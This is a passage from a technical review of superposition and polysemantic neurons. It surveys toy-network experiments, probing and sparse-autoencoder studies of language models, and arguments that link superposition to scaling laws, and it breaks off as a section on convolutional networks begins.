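*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a network that seemed to allow such a measurement. The paper used it to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The network had 50 ReLU neurons and had to compute ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse inputs. The obvious solution without sharing neurons is to give 50 features a neuron each and ignore the other 50. This "naive" solution has an average loss of 0.0833 per feature, after dividing by the probability that a feature is active. The trained network had a lower loss, which suggested that it was computing more than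 50 functions.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network first placed its 100 inputs along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output, where the target was x + ReLU(x). Random directions are only approximately at right angles, so a little of each input leaked into the others' outputs along the way. The neurons could lower the loss by correcting this leakage. Their actual target was

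y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M describes the mixing between inputs.

When Bhagat and colleagues set the mixing matrix M to zero, networks trained on sparse inputs no longer beat the naive solution. A network trained with mixing and then trained further without it immediately returned to the naive loss, so the better solution itself depended on the mixing. Random matrices worked about as well as the original M. As the random mixing got stronger, the loss first fell and then rose. The trained weights were concentrated in the roughly 50 directions in which M was most positive. Weights that Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from M alone also beat the naive solution, but by less than the trained network did, so the explanation is incomplete.

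Without mixing, the network could not do much better than the naive solution, for the same reason that sharing didn't help the storage autoencoder with a linear output. Its neurons add a weighted sum of 50 activations to the output. The 100 values of ReLU(x) are equally large on average and almost uncorrelated, so this sum can capture only about half of their total size. If each feature is active 2 percent of the time, no choice of weights can reduce the squared error by more than 0.75 percent relative to the naive solution, and the possible reduction shrinks as features become rarer. The mixing term makes the target larger in some directions and smaller in others, so 50 dimensions can capture more than half of it.

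The absolute-value network also used squared error, but this limit does not apply to it because its output ReLU lets the final outputs span more dimensions than there are neurons. This probably explains why squared error led to sharing there but not here.

### Changing the loss

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixing, and varied the loss. Each of the 100 inputs was active 2 percent of the time. Training with squared error again produced the naive solution, but training with the fourth power of the error produced a network that computed all 100 functions about equally well.

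They measured the difference by dividing the standard deviation of the error across features by its mean. This ratio is close to 1 if half the features have no error and the other half have the same large error, and 0 if all features have the same error. The ratio was 0.999 for squared error. It was between 0.028 and 0.046 for exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and hardly varied across ten random starts. The naive solution's fourth-power loss was 28 times the trained network's.

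The exponent matters because the two solutions make different kinds of errors. The naive network makes large errors on half the features, while the shared one makes small errors on many outputs. One error of 1 counts as much as a hundred errors of 0.1 under squared error, and as much as ten thousand under the fourth power. The shared network's outputs rise by only about 0.81 for each unit of positive input. With 50 neurons, this slope implies that its squared error on inputs with a single positive feature is at least 38 percent higher than the naive network's. For the same data and architecture, sharing is therefore worse under squared error but far better under the fourth power.

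Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out most of how the shared network operates. Each feature has a code of 5 to 7 neurons, whose input weights for that feature are about 0.34. The other neurons have slightly negative weights for it, so the ReLU sets their outputs to zero when the feature is active alone with a positive value. Each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 features. The output weights nearly match a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the standard way to undo a matrix as far as possible.

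To test this account, they took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on the neurons of another feature's code. For every pair with codes of equal length, the other feature's output was then the strongest. Replacing all the weights with a description that uses only the list of codes and three numbers raised the loss by just 13 percent. Codes they designed to have little overlap between features worked equally well, while random codes chosen without limiting overlap had nearly twice the trained network's loss. They could not fully explain why the trained weights vary within a code.

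The codes resemble the random subsets in the universal-AND construction, although this network has only one layer and works with continuous values. A larger version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread its error evenly, but the researchers didn't check it for the same codes.

For this task, whether gradient descent produces shared computation depends on the exponent in the loss, even with the same network, optimizer and sparse data, so shared computation is not a generic result of gradient descent. To infer that a trained network computes in superposition, one has to know which errors its training penalises most, as well as that neurons are scarce and features are rare.

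### Networks trained on logic and on probabilities

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on universal AND, the task of computing the AND of every pair of inputs. The networks usually had 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs. They learned to compute the ANDs with shared neurons. Each neuron received all the inputs, with a weight of about 0.1 for three quarters of them and about −0.25 for the rest, whereas in the method of Hänni and colleagues each neuron receives only a small subset. A network with most of its weights fixed at zero could not use the learned solution.

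For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into groups by the signs of their two weights. The readout adds the groups in which the signs agree and subtracts those in which they differ. If both inputs are active, only the neurons with two positive weights respond strongly, and the result is positive. If only one is active, the groups cancel. Other active inputs add noise, which averages out over many neurons. With ten or more active inputs, some of the narrower networks output about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs instead of their AND.

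Here, too, the loss gave small errors on inactive outputs less influence than plain squared error would. With three active inputs, only 3 of the 4,950 ANDs are true. Newgas grouped the pairs by whether they had zero, one or two active inputs and weighted the errors so that each group counted equally. The three true ANDs therefore got a third of the total weight.

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained networks with cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network for giving the right answer a low probability. One network, with 16 hidden neurons, was trained to detect whether any of eight ANDs was true. It learned overlapping codes much like those in Adler and Shavit's construction. Six neurons together detected one of the ANDs, and one of those neurons also helped detect three other ANDs. But the network had twice as many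 neurons as ANDs, so it didn't need to share neurons between them. In harder tests, with four-input ANDs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons, training errors began to appear once there were as many ANDs as neurons. These experiments are good evidence that training produces shared codes, but weaker evidence that trained networks can use them to compute many more functions than they have neurons.

Networks can also find shortcuts that don't need such codes. In the athlete study, a six-neuron network trained on the task had a couple of neurons that worked as in the handmade version. Others gave each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score, so that correct pairs cancelled to zero. Two such neurons can recognise any number of pairs, as long as no name appears in more than one. But they don't record which athlete the network has recognised, so a network that needs this information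 later can't rely on them alone.

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, studied a task closer to what language models do. A small ReLU network received a few tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary much larger than its width, and had to divide the probability evenly among them. The loss was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for fixed targets differs from the cross-entropy used to train language models only by a constant. The network represented each token with a few neurons, and assigned high probability to tokens whose neurons were all on. A Bloom filter, a data structure for storing sets, works the same way. Occasionally the input tokens together switched on all the neurons of a token that wasn't in the input, and that token also received a share of the probability. So the network was nearly exact on most inputs and clearly wrong on a few, instead of slightly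 wrong on all. Gibson could explain only part of how the trained weights achieve this, and knows of no evidence that language models use the same mechanism.

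## Neuron mixing in networks with width to spare

Several experiments show that neurons can represent several features even when a layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so a shortage of neurons is not the only cause of mixing. The starting weights, learning rate and task also affect how mixed the neurons become. Most of these experiments examined single neurons rather than the angles between feature directions, so they are better evidence about polysemanticity than about superposition.

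### Collisions at initialisation

Lecomte and colleagues, in *Incidental polysemanticity*, studied an autoencoder much like the one in "Toy Models of Superposition", but with at least as many hidden neurons (m) as features (n). It has no biases, and exactly one feature is active in each training input, with value 1. The loss includes a penalty on the absolute values of the hidden activations, which favours using few neurons for each feature:

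L = Σᵢ [ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁ ]

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The first term favours directions of length 1, and the second penalises pairs of directions that point partly the same way.

Giving each feature its own neuron minimises this loss. But the loss is exactly the same if one feature has a positive weight on a neuron and another has an equally large negative weight on it, because the output ReLU removes the negative readings.

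Which of these solutions training reaches depends on the random starting weights. At first every feature has a small weight on every neuron. The first term of the loss makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all weights at the same rate. Leaving out constant factors and interference, a weight of absolute size u therefore changes at the rate

(1 − |wᵢ|²)u − λ

Weights larger than λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²) grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero. As the feature's direction approaches length 1, this threshold rises and more weights fall below it, until only one is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

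The largest starting weights of two features, say dogs and airplanes, are on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them loses its weight on that neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU hides the overlap and nothing separates the features. About half of the collisions should therefore survive, which gives an expected number of shared neurons of

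n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/(4m)

For example, 256 features form 32,640 pairs. With 256 neurons, about 64 neurons should have two features each, leaving another 64 with none. With 4,096 neurons, or sixteen per feature, about four neurons should still have two features. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range, and the results fit the formula well. Getting the expected number below one would take more than 16,000 neurons, so widening the layer is a very inefficient way to prevent this kind of mixing.

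Rotating the axes wouldn't remove the mixing either, because the two features on a shared neuron have opposite directions. A ReLU can recover both, so the pair meets Prieto and colleagues' criteria for superposition. But the layer as a whole has no more features than dimensions. With 256 neurons, training packs 256 features into about 192 dimensions and leaves the rest unused.

The main doubt about this result is whether it would hold for data in which features are sometimes active together. A commenter on the post predicted that much less sharing would remain in that case, because opposite pairs would then cause errors that separate neurons would avoid. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features very rarely occur together in practice, so they expected the effect to persist. They agreed that someone should test this.

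The penalty on activations is also uncommon in real networks. It is needed here because it gives the hidden layer a privileged basis. Without one, asking which neuron represents a feature would mean little. A later workshop paper from the same project, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, reports that noise in the neurons can also lead to incidental polysemanticity. A possible reason, given in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, is that training a network to handle noise has the same effect as adding loss terms that make neurons fire sparsely.

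Because this mixing depends on chance, changing the course of training might undo it. Lecomte and colleagues propose copying a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and training further. They hope each copy will then specialise in one feature, but they did not test this. They also don't know how much of the polysemanticity in real networks is incidental.

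### Similar losses, different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found that training can reach solutions with nearly the same loss but very different neurons. They compressed 512 features into 64 dimensions with a fixed random matrix, and trained a network with one layer of ReLU neurons to recover them. Each feature was active with probability 1/64, so eight were active on average. The features were in superposition in the input by design, but the layer usually had 1,024 neurons, two for each feature.

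To measure mixing, they switched on one feature at a time and recorded how strongly each neuron responded. They called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9 percent of its total response.

Higher learning rates produced more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate in one series, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, 5 had two, and 4 had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features, and the researchers could not work out how these networks recovered them.

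The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which cut off small amounts of interference, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried starting all biases near −1. At that value no neuron fires, so none receives a gradient and training can't begin. To fix this, they added a weak pull towards zero, which slowly raised the biases until neurons began to fire. They switched the pull off for the second half of training, so the final networks minimised the original loss. These networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with about the same loss as before.

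Even the most monosemantic networks still had 65 polysemantic neurons, one more than their 64 input dimensions. Networks with 32 and 128 input dimensions had 33 and 130. Together these neurons compute a linear correction to the output, so the mixing helps with the task and is not the result of accidental collisions.

The method also worked less well in other settings. Networks with negative starting biases had slightly higher loss than the more mixed ones at 256 to 512 neurons, and slightly lower loss above 512. When about 128 features were active at once, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no neurons were monosemantic. In a harder task, computing absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss, but training still led several networks that started with negative biases to largely polysemantic solutions with higher loss. Weakening the pull on the biases solved this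 problem.

These experiments show that networks with the same final loss can differ in how mixed their neurons are, but they don't show how much the feature directions overlap.

### Evolved and trained networks that draw the same picture

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that produce the same output but came from very different searches. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users chose one or more parents from a set of 15 images, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT mutated and recombined the networks that generated the chosen images to create the next generation. NEAT starts with small networks and occasionally adds neurons and connections. Users could continue from images that others had published, and the search as a whole had no fixed target.

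Each network draws only one image. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The finished image therefore shows the network's output for every input. Plotting a hidden neuron's activation at every pixel likewise shows what that neuron computes.

Gradient descent got stuck when Kumar and colleagues applied it to the irregular wiring of an evolved network, so they rewrote each evolved network as an ordinary layered one that does the same computation, with extra neurons that only pass values along. They then replaced the weights with random ones and trained each network for 100,000 steps to reproduce the original image of a skull, a butterfly or an apple. The trained networks' images looked the same as the originals. Each architecture could also represent the evolved solution, so a lack of room can't explain why training found a different one.

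In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only in the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network it distorted the image and usually broke the symmetry.

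Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation, fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, with several separate mechanisms, and entangled because properties that should vary independently, such as the size of the apple and the shape of its stem, change together. They hypothesize that training a network for a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, including in large models. They suggest that superposition and polysemantic neurons are likely consequences, but the visual comparison doesn't test this. Fracture differs from superposition because it means using several mechanisms where one would do.

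The choice of axes probably doesn't fully explain why the trained networks look disorganised, although Kumar and colleagues could not try every possible set. When they plotted each layer of the trained skull network along its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most, the patterns became only slightly more orderly. They also changed weights along random directions, a test that doesn't favour any set of axes. The evolved network still produced recognisable variations of the skull, and the trained one still produced distortions. Networks with only ReLU neurons were disorganised as well.

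The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradient descent, because the two searches differed in almost every other respect. Picbreeder's users found symmetry long before anyone found the skull, and later networks inherited it. Users may also have favoured networks whose mutations produced interesting images, which would select for weights with orderly effects. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work that used NEAT without human users to evolve networks towards a fixed target, a Picbreeder image. Those networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent.

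The evidence is also limited to three images and very small networks, each trained on a single image. Kumar and colleagues judged the internal patterns by eye. They tried to choose weight changes that showed both methods at their best, and they published the full set. They don't know whether a network trained on many skull images would represent symmetry only once.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models chose the parents instead of people. In one network from this search that draws a skull, changing weights altered the image fairly smoothly, but the weights did not neatly control features such as the mouth or the eyes. A search without human users can therefore avoid some of the disorder, although this is only one example.

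Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, used a score instead of judging by eye. They changed each nonzero weight and asked an AI model whether the image still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the fraction of weights for which it did. When they kept an evolved network's special wiring and retrained the other weights, gradient descent produced partly symmetric internal patterns. They also repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer and retrained the rest, which in one case reduced 5,477 weights to 343. This gave scores above zero for all three images, while three standard pruning methods scored zero with the same number of weights. The score also depended strongly on depth. The score is imperfect, since a weight with no effect on the image would also count towards it, but the results suggest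 that the disorder depends on the architecture as well as on gradient descent.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the internal difference affects later learning. They repeatedly trained networks on only part of an image, first towards a variation and then back to the original, and measured the damage to the rest. The evolved networks forgot substantially less than the trained ones when the variation, such as a skull opening its mouth, suited their internal organisation. Adding a loss term that trained new networks to copy the evolved networks' internal representations also reduced forgetting, so gradient descent can learn at least some of this organisation when the loss rewards it.

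### Holding several words at once

Ordinary training can also produce selective neurons even when no term in the loss encourages selectivity. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) trained a recurrent network to hold several words in memory at once. It learned units that each responded to one particular letter or word.

Their explanation is the "superposition catastrophe", an older term in which superposition means adding patterns of activity together. When the network adds the distributed patterns of several words, the blend is often ambiguous, as with the binary code for coloured shapes. In an example from the University of Bristol, the names RACHEL, MONICA and JOEY cause no such confusion if each has its own unit.

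Holding several items at once isn't always enough to make a network learn selective units. An earlier recurrent network by Botvinick and Plaut recalled lists of letters with a distributed code, although it had 200 hidden units for only 26 letters. *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015) followed up by examining when such networks learn selective units. The researchers combined 30 speech sounds into 1,000 possible words and trained two networks, each with 200 hidden units, to recall lists of up to nine words. One network learned from a vocabulary of 30 words and the other from 300.

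Both networks could recall lists of familiar words, but only the one trained on 300 words could recall lists of new ones. Recording the hidden units' responses and removing units one at a time showed that networks learned selective units when they succeeded with new words. Earlier models that succeeded on new items also had selective units, while those that failed had distributed codes. With a small vocabulary, a network may be able to rely on patterns specific to the words it knows, while a larger vocabulary may favor representing the sounds separately. But the network with the larger vocabulary also trained for 15 million trials instead of 3 million, so longer training may have contributed.

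These results fit those from the toy autoencoders, in which sharing dimensions increased the error more when more features were active together. But they concern only single units, and a network can have a selective unit for one sound while the directions of its other features overlap.

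## Evidence of superposition in transformer language models

Language models very probably use superposition, but the evidence is less direct than in toy models because nobody has a complete list of any language model's features. Most studies therefore examine a small sample of features or estimate the total with a tool that has its own biases.

### Compound words and French text

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for more than 100 chosen features in seven models of the open Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, linear classifiers that read at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 detects a feature, a single neuron tracks it, but a feature that takes several neurons to detect may be spread across them. The probes read neurons in the models' MLP layers, which apply a nonlinear function to each neuron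 and so have a privileged basis.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in how models process compound words. A model receives "social security" as two tokens, and the separate words give little idea of what the pair means. They chose 21 such compounds and searched for neurons that fire on the pair but not when either word appears with a different word. They found many that seemed to do this almost perfectly. On a much larger sample of text, though, the same neurons also fired on a wide variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

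Adding the activations of several of these neurons removed most of the ambiguity. For example, three neurons in one layer all respond to "social security", and each also responds to many other phrases, but these mostly differ from neuron to neuron. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. The handmade athlete network used its shared neurons similarly.

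Features for word pairs should be easy to store in superposition. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, but only one pair can end at each position in a text, so two of these features are never active together. An idealised construction for storing them this way uses large input weights and strongly negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues found that combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers, which suggests that superposition is heaviest there.

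None of this demonstrates that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The 21 compounds are far fewer than the thousands of neurons in a layer, so the argument relies on the plausible assumption that the layer represents a huge number of other phrases equally well. A successful probe also doesn't show that later layers use the sum it computes.

Composition can look like superposition too. A probe might need three neurons to detect living female soccer players because the model has separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. This explanation fits the compound words poorly, since the neurons that respond to them fire on unrelated phrases.

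For features that describe a whole passage, by contrast, single neurons seemed to respond almost exclusively to one feature, such as French text, code in the language Go, or patent documents. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, setting one neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8 percent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons, setting one neuron to zero raised it by only 0.2 percent.

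We can't tell from the smaller effect whether the larger model has more or less superposition. It may have several neurons for French, or separate neurons for narrower properties such as French verbs, and either would reduce the effect of losing one neuron even if no feature directions overlap. It is also hard to prove that such a neuron is monosemantic. The French neuron fires on French names in non-French text, and a random sample could easily miss a very rare second feature.

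On average across features, probes needed fewer neurons as models grew, but the trend was uneven. Single neurons for some facts appeared only in the larger models. Other features seemed to split, with a general neuron for capital letters, for example, giving way to separate ones for abbreviations and for constants in code. The number of neurons needed for compound words hardly changed, and for those, at least, a hundredfold increase in parameters did not lead to dedicated neurons.

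### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Probing finds only features that someone thought to look for. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Each autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, called latents, and uses them to reconstruct the model's activations. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

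| Latents in the dictionary | Share that never fired in 10 million tokens | Latents left | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

Anthropic has not published the model's width, but large language models typically have residual streams with thousands of dimensions. Even if only one in a hundred of the 12 million live latents corresponded to a separate feature, there would be 120,000 features. Features therefore likely greatly outnumber dimensions, but we can't infer how many features there are from the number of latents.

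One reason is that researchers choose the dictionary's size. As it grows, a latent can split into several more specific ones, as the latent for San Francisco did. The model hasn't changed, so concluding that it now has ten more features for the city would be odd.

The count can also be too low. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found that their largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. Whether a concept had its own latent depended strongly on how often it occurred in the training text. The chance was 50 percent for a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents to have an even chance.

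A missing latent doesn't mean the model lacks the concept, either. Latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Templeton and colleagues have no estimate of the total number of features and think they are quite likely orders of magnitude short of it. These difficulties would remain even if the other known failures of sparse autoencoders were fixed.

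### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to get a more stable number by weighting latents by how much the model uses them. If pᵢ is latent i's share of the total activation over a large sample, the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one of them has 97 percent of the activation and the others 1 percent each, F is only about 1.2. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of neurons and treat any ratio above 1 as superposition. On 100 toy autoencoders, this ratio correlated at 0.94 with a measurement taken directly from the weights.

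In one early MLP layer of Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active, but F was only 5,600. The paper also gives a peak of about 10,000 for the same layer, which is 20 times the layer's width. Both values are far above the width, but neither is a reliable absolute count.

Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing F between networks only under identical settings, because it can depend on the autoencoder's dictionary size and sparsity penalty. In one test, a network with 64 hidden neurons had to report whether certain groups of input bits contained an odd or even number of ones, a task with a limited number of meaningful features. F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but with a weak penalty it kept rising at every size tested, because the autoencoder kept splitting the same features into smaller pieces.

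The measure is also biased toward underestimating superposition, because rare features are the most likely to share dimensions but rare latents add little to F. A network could represent more features than it has neurons and still get a ratio below 1.

In the same study, Bereska and colleagues examined small transformers that seem to do without superposition. These models reverse or sort short sequences, and some were compiled from a written program while others were trained from scratch. F was about 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. When the researchers compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions than that, performance deteriorated and then collapsed, and the effective features never outnumbered the dimensions. They attribute this to the tasks using most of their features on every input, so that the features aren't sparse enough to share dimensions. The collapse in performance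 is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the bias of the entropy measure. If they are right, superposition in language models results from the rarity of features in text as well as from the transformer architecture.

### Why loss might fall as one over width

Language models' loss falls with size, following a fairly regular power law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that superposition explains part of this pattern. They trained autoencoders like those of Elhage and colleagues on features of unequal frequency. To control superposition without changing the data, they modified weight decay, which is commonly used in training to shrink the weights at every step. Ordinary decay left many features with vectors of almost zero length, while a reversed version pushed every feature's vector towards length 1.

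With little superposition, a network of width m stores roughly the m most frequent features, and its loss comes from the features it leaves out. If the i-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13 percent.

With strong superposition, the network stores every feature and its loss comes from interference. Suppose only feature j is active, with value x. The output for another feature i then receives a false signal of (wᵢ · wⱼ)x, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the two features' directions, and the squared error is (wᵢ · wⱼ)²x² before the bias and ReLU reduce it. If the directions are random unit vectors in m dimensions, (wᵢ · wⱼ)² averages 1/m, because a unit vector's squared components add up to 1 and a random direction favours no axis. Doubling the width m therefore halves the average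 squared interference.

Training can arrange the directions better than chance, but not by much. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, the mean squared overlap can't be lower than (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. In the simulations, loss fell roughly as 1/m for very different frequency distributions. When a few features were far more common than the rest (α above about 1.5), loss fell faster, with an exponent of about 2(α − 1).

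Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output head, the matrix that converts the final residual stream into one score per token. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the models' losses to

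L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part that doesn't depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of language itself. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, a series that DeepMind trained to study scaling, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results.

These exponents are close to 1, but they are weak evidence about superposition inside the network. The output head has a row for every token, so it must fit more than 50,000 rows into a few thousand dimensions. The rows could avoid overlapping only if most shrank to zero. The measured overlaps show that training spreads the token directions about as evenly as geometry allows, but not how many other features the middle layers represent or in what directions.

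Wider models in a family usually also have more layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that processing in these layers contributes to the loss, but they haven't determined how. To explain the overall exponent, they suppose that this contribution shrinks at a similar rate. They also cite an earlier theory that predicts loss inversely proportional to width for another reason, namely that many parts of a network do the same task and their noise averages out. They think this theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary. In their survey, Shi and colleagues conclude that the fits support the account of the output head but don't establish why the loss of the whole network scales as it does. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss responds to changes in width or feature frequency.

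If Liu and colleagues are right, a model must be ten times as wide to have a tenth of the interference. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows with width m roughly as m^2.52, so that would require about 330 times as many parameters. Liu and colleagues suspect that this kind of scaling is reaching its limits because it is so inefficient, and they propose encouraging superposition to improve the performance of smaller models. Developers who did this would probably make their models harder to interpret.

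### Training speed and model shape

Superposition may also affect how quickly a model learns. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small student network to copy a teacher that multiplies each of 1,024 features by a fixed number. A student with 1,024 dimensions learned the features one after another, starting with the most common. For one distribution of frequencies, its loss fell in proportion to t^−0.09, where t is training time. At that rate, halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as much training time.

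Other students received the features through a fixed random projection into fewer dimensions, which forced them into superposition. During the middle of training, their loss fell roughly as 1/t, so doubling the training time roughly halved it. This rate hardly depended on the features' frequencies. Chen and colleagues explain that the projection mixes the features, so each update to the weights improves rare and common ones together. Later the loss levelled off because the students were too narrow to copy the teacher exactly.

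The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of superposition, because the narrow students also had a bias and a ReLU that the full-width student lacked, and the exponent near 1 appeared only with both. The researchers did not test a language model, and they imposed the overlapping directions themselves, so the experiment can't show that gradient descent would produce them.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained very small language models. They compared 152 combinations of depth and width at twelve parameter budgets between 0.3 million and 50 million. The number of parameters in a transformer is roughly proportional to its depth times the square of its width, so at a fixed budget a wider model has to be shallower. The best depth grew as about P^0.46, where P is the number of parameters, which means the best width grew as about P^0.27. With ten times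 the parameters, the best model would be about 2.9 times deeper and 1.9 times wider.

Sun and colleagues also measured what they call gradient superposition, which combines how strongly a model's outputs respond to its inputs with how much the responses to different inputs overlap. From 10 million parameters upwards, model shapes with lower loss tended to have less gradient superposition, with correlations of at least 0.95 within each parameter budget. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the two were almost unrelated. Sun and colleagues note that this measure doesn't count features. A low value can simply mean that the model's outputs are less sensitive to its inputs. Their result about width is more relevant here, but their models read single bytes instead of a large vocabulary of tokens, and the result may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

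### Whether widening would ever end the shortage

The data for the autoencoders that Guo and colleagues studied contain exactly 10,000 features, so a wide enough autoencoder would not need superposition. Language may not have a fixed number of features. There are always rarer towns, people, chemical compounds and software libraries, and a model predicts text about them better if it can represent them. A wider model might use its new dimensions to store more of these features, and so have as many features per dimension as before.

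Word frequencies make this argument plausible. In natural language, the frequency of the i-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/i, a pattern called Zipf's law. If features follow the same law, those ranked from 10,000 to 100,000 occur about as often in total as those ranked from 1,000 to 10,000, because there are ten times as many of them and each is about ten times rarer. The potential gain from storing each successive group would therefore stay about the same, while each group would contain ten times as many features as the one before.

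Some findings fit this picture. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for certain facts only in the larger Pythia models, and the larger dictionaries trained on Claude contained latents for rarer concepts. The toy autoencoders store rare features last. Guo and colleagues also cite work by Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow models to imitate a larger language model. Below a certain width, their loss hit a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to features the models had discarded.

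The shortage of dimensions persists as long as the number of useful features grows at least as fast as the width. In the models of Sun and colleagues, width grows as P^0.27, where P is the number of parameters. If the number of features grew only as the square root of P, it would still outpace the width. A tenfold increase in parameters would then bring 3.2 times as many features but only 1.9 times as many dimensions.

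The weakest step is the assumption that each new fact needs a new feature. A model could store a town's founding year in the weights between existing features, and it could represent the town itself by combining features for its region, its size and a few letters of its name. Training text is also finite, and a fact that appears only once or twice may lower the loss too little for the model to learn it. In either case, the number of features might grow much more slowly than the number of facts, and the model's width could catch up with the number of features.

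A direct test would train a series of models on the same text with the same depth, changing only the width. The text could include invented facts about invented places, so that researchers would know the number of places and how often each occurs. They could then count the places that one fixed type of decoder can read from each model, and divide by the model's width. If this ratio fell steadily as models became wider, width would be relieving the shortage of dimensions. If it stayed level or rose while the models kept adding rarer places, the argument that wider models still run short of dimensions would be much stronger. Repeating the experiment with more invented places would show whether the width needed to store them all keeps increasing with their number. Sparse autoencoders are a poor choice for the count, since the size of the dictionary affects which rare concepts get a latent.

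## Convolutional, graph and forecasting networks

Language may be unusually favourable to superposition because it has an enormous number of rare features. Networks that classify images, label graphs or forecast numerical series show how far superposition extends beyond language.

### Curves, cats and cars in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from 2014 whose categories include about a hundred kinds of dog. It is a convolutional network, meaning each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image to detect one pattern wherever it appears.

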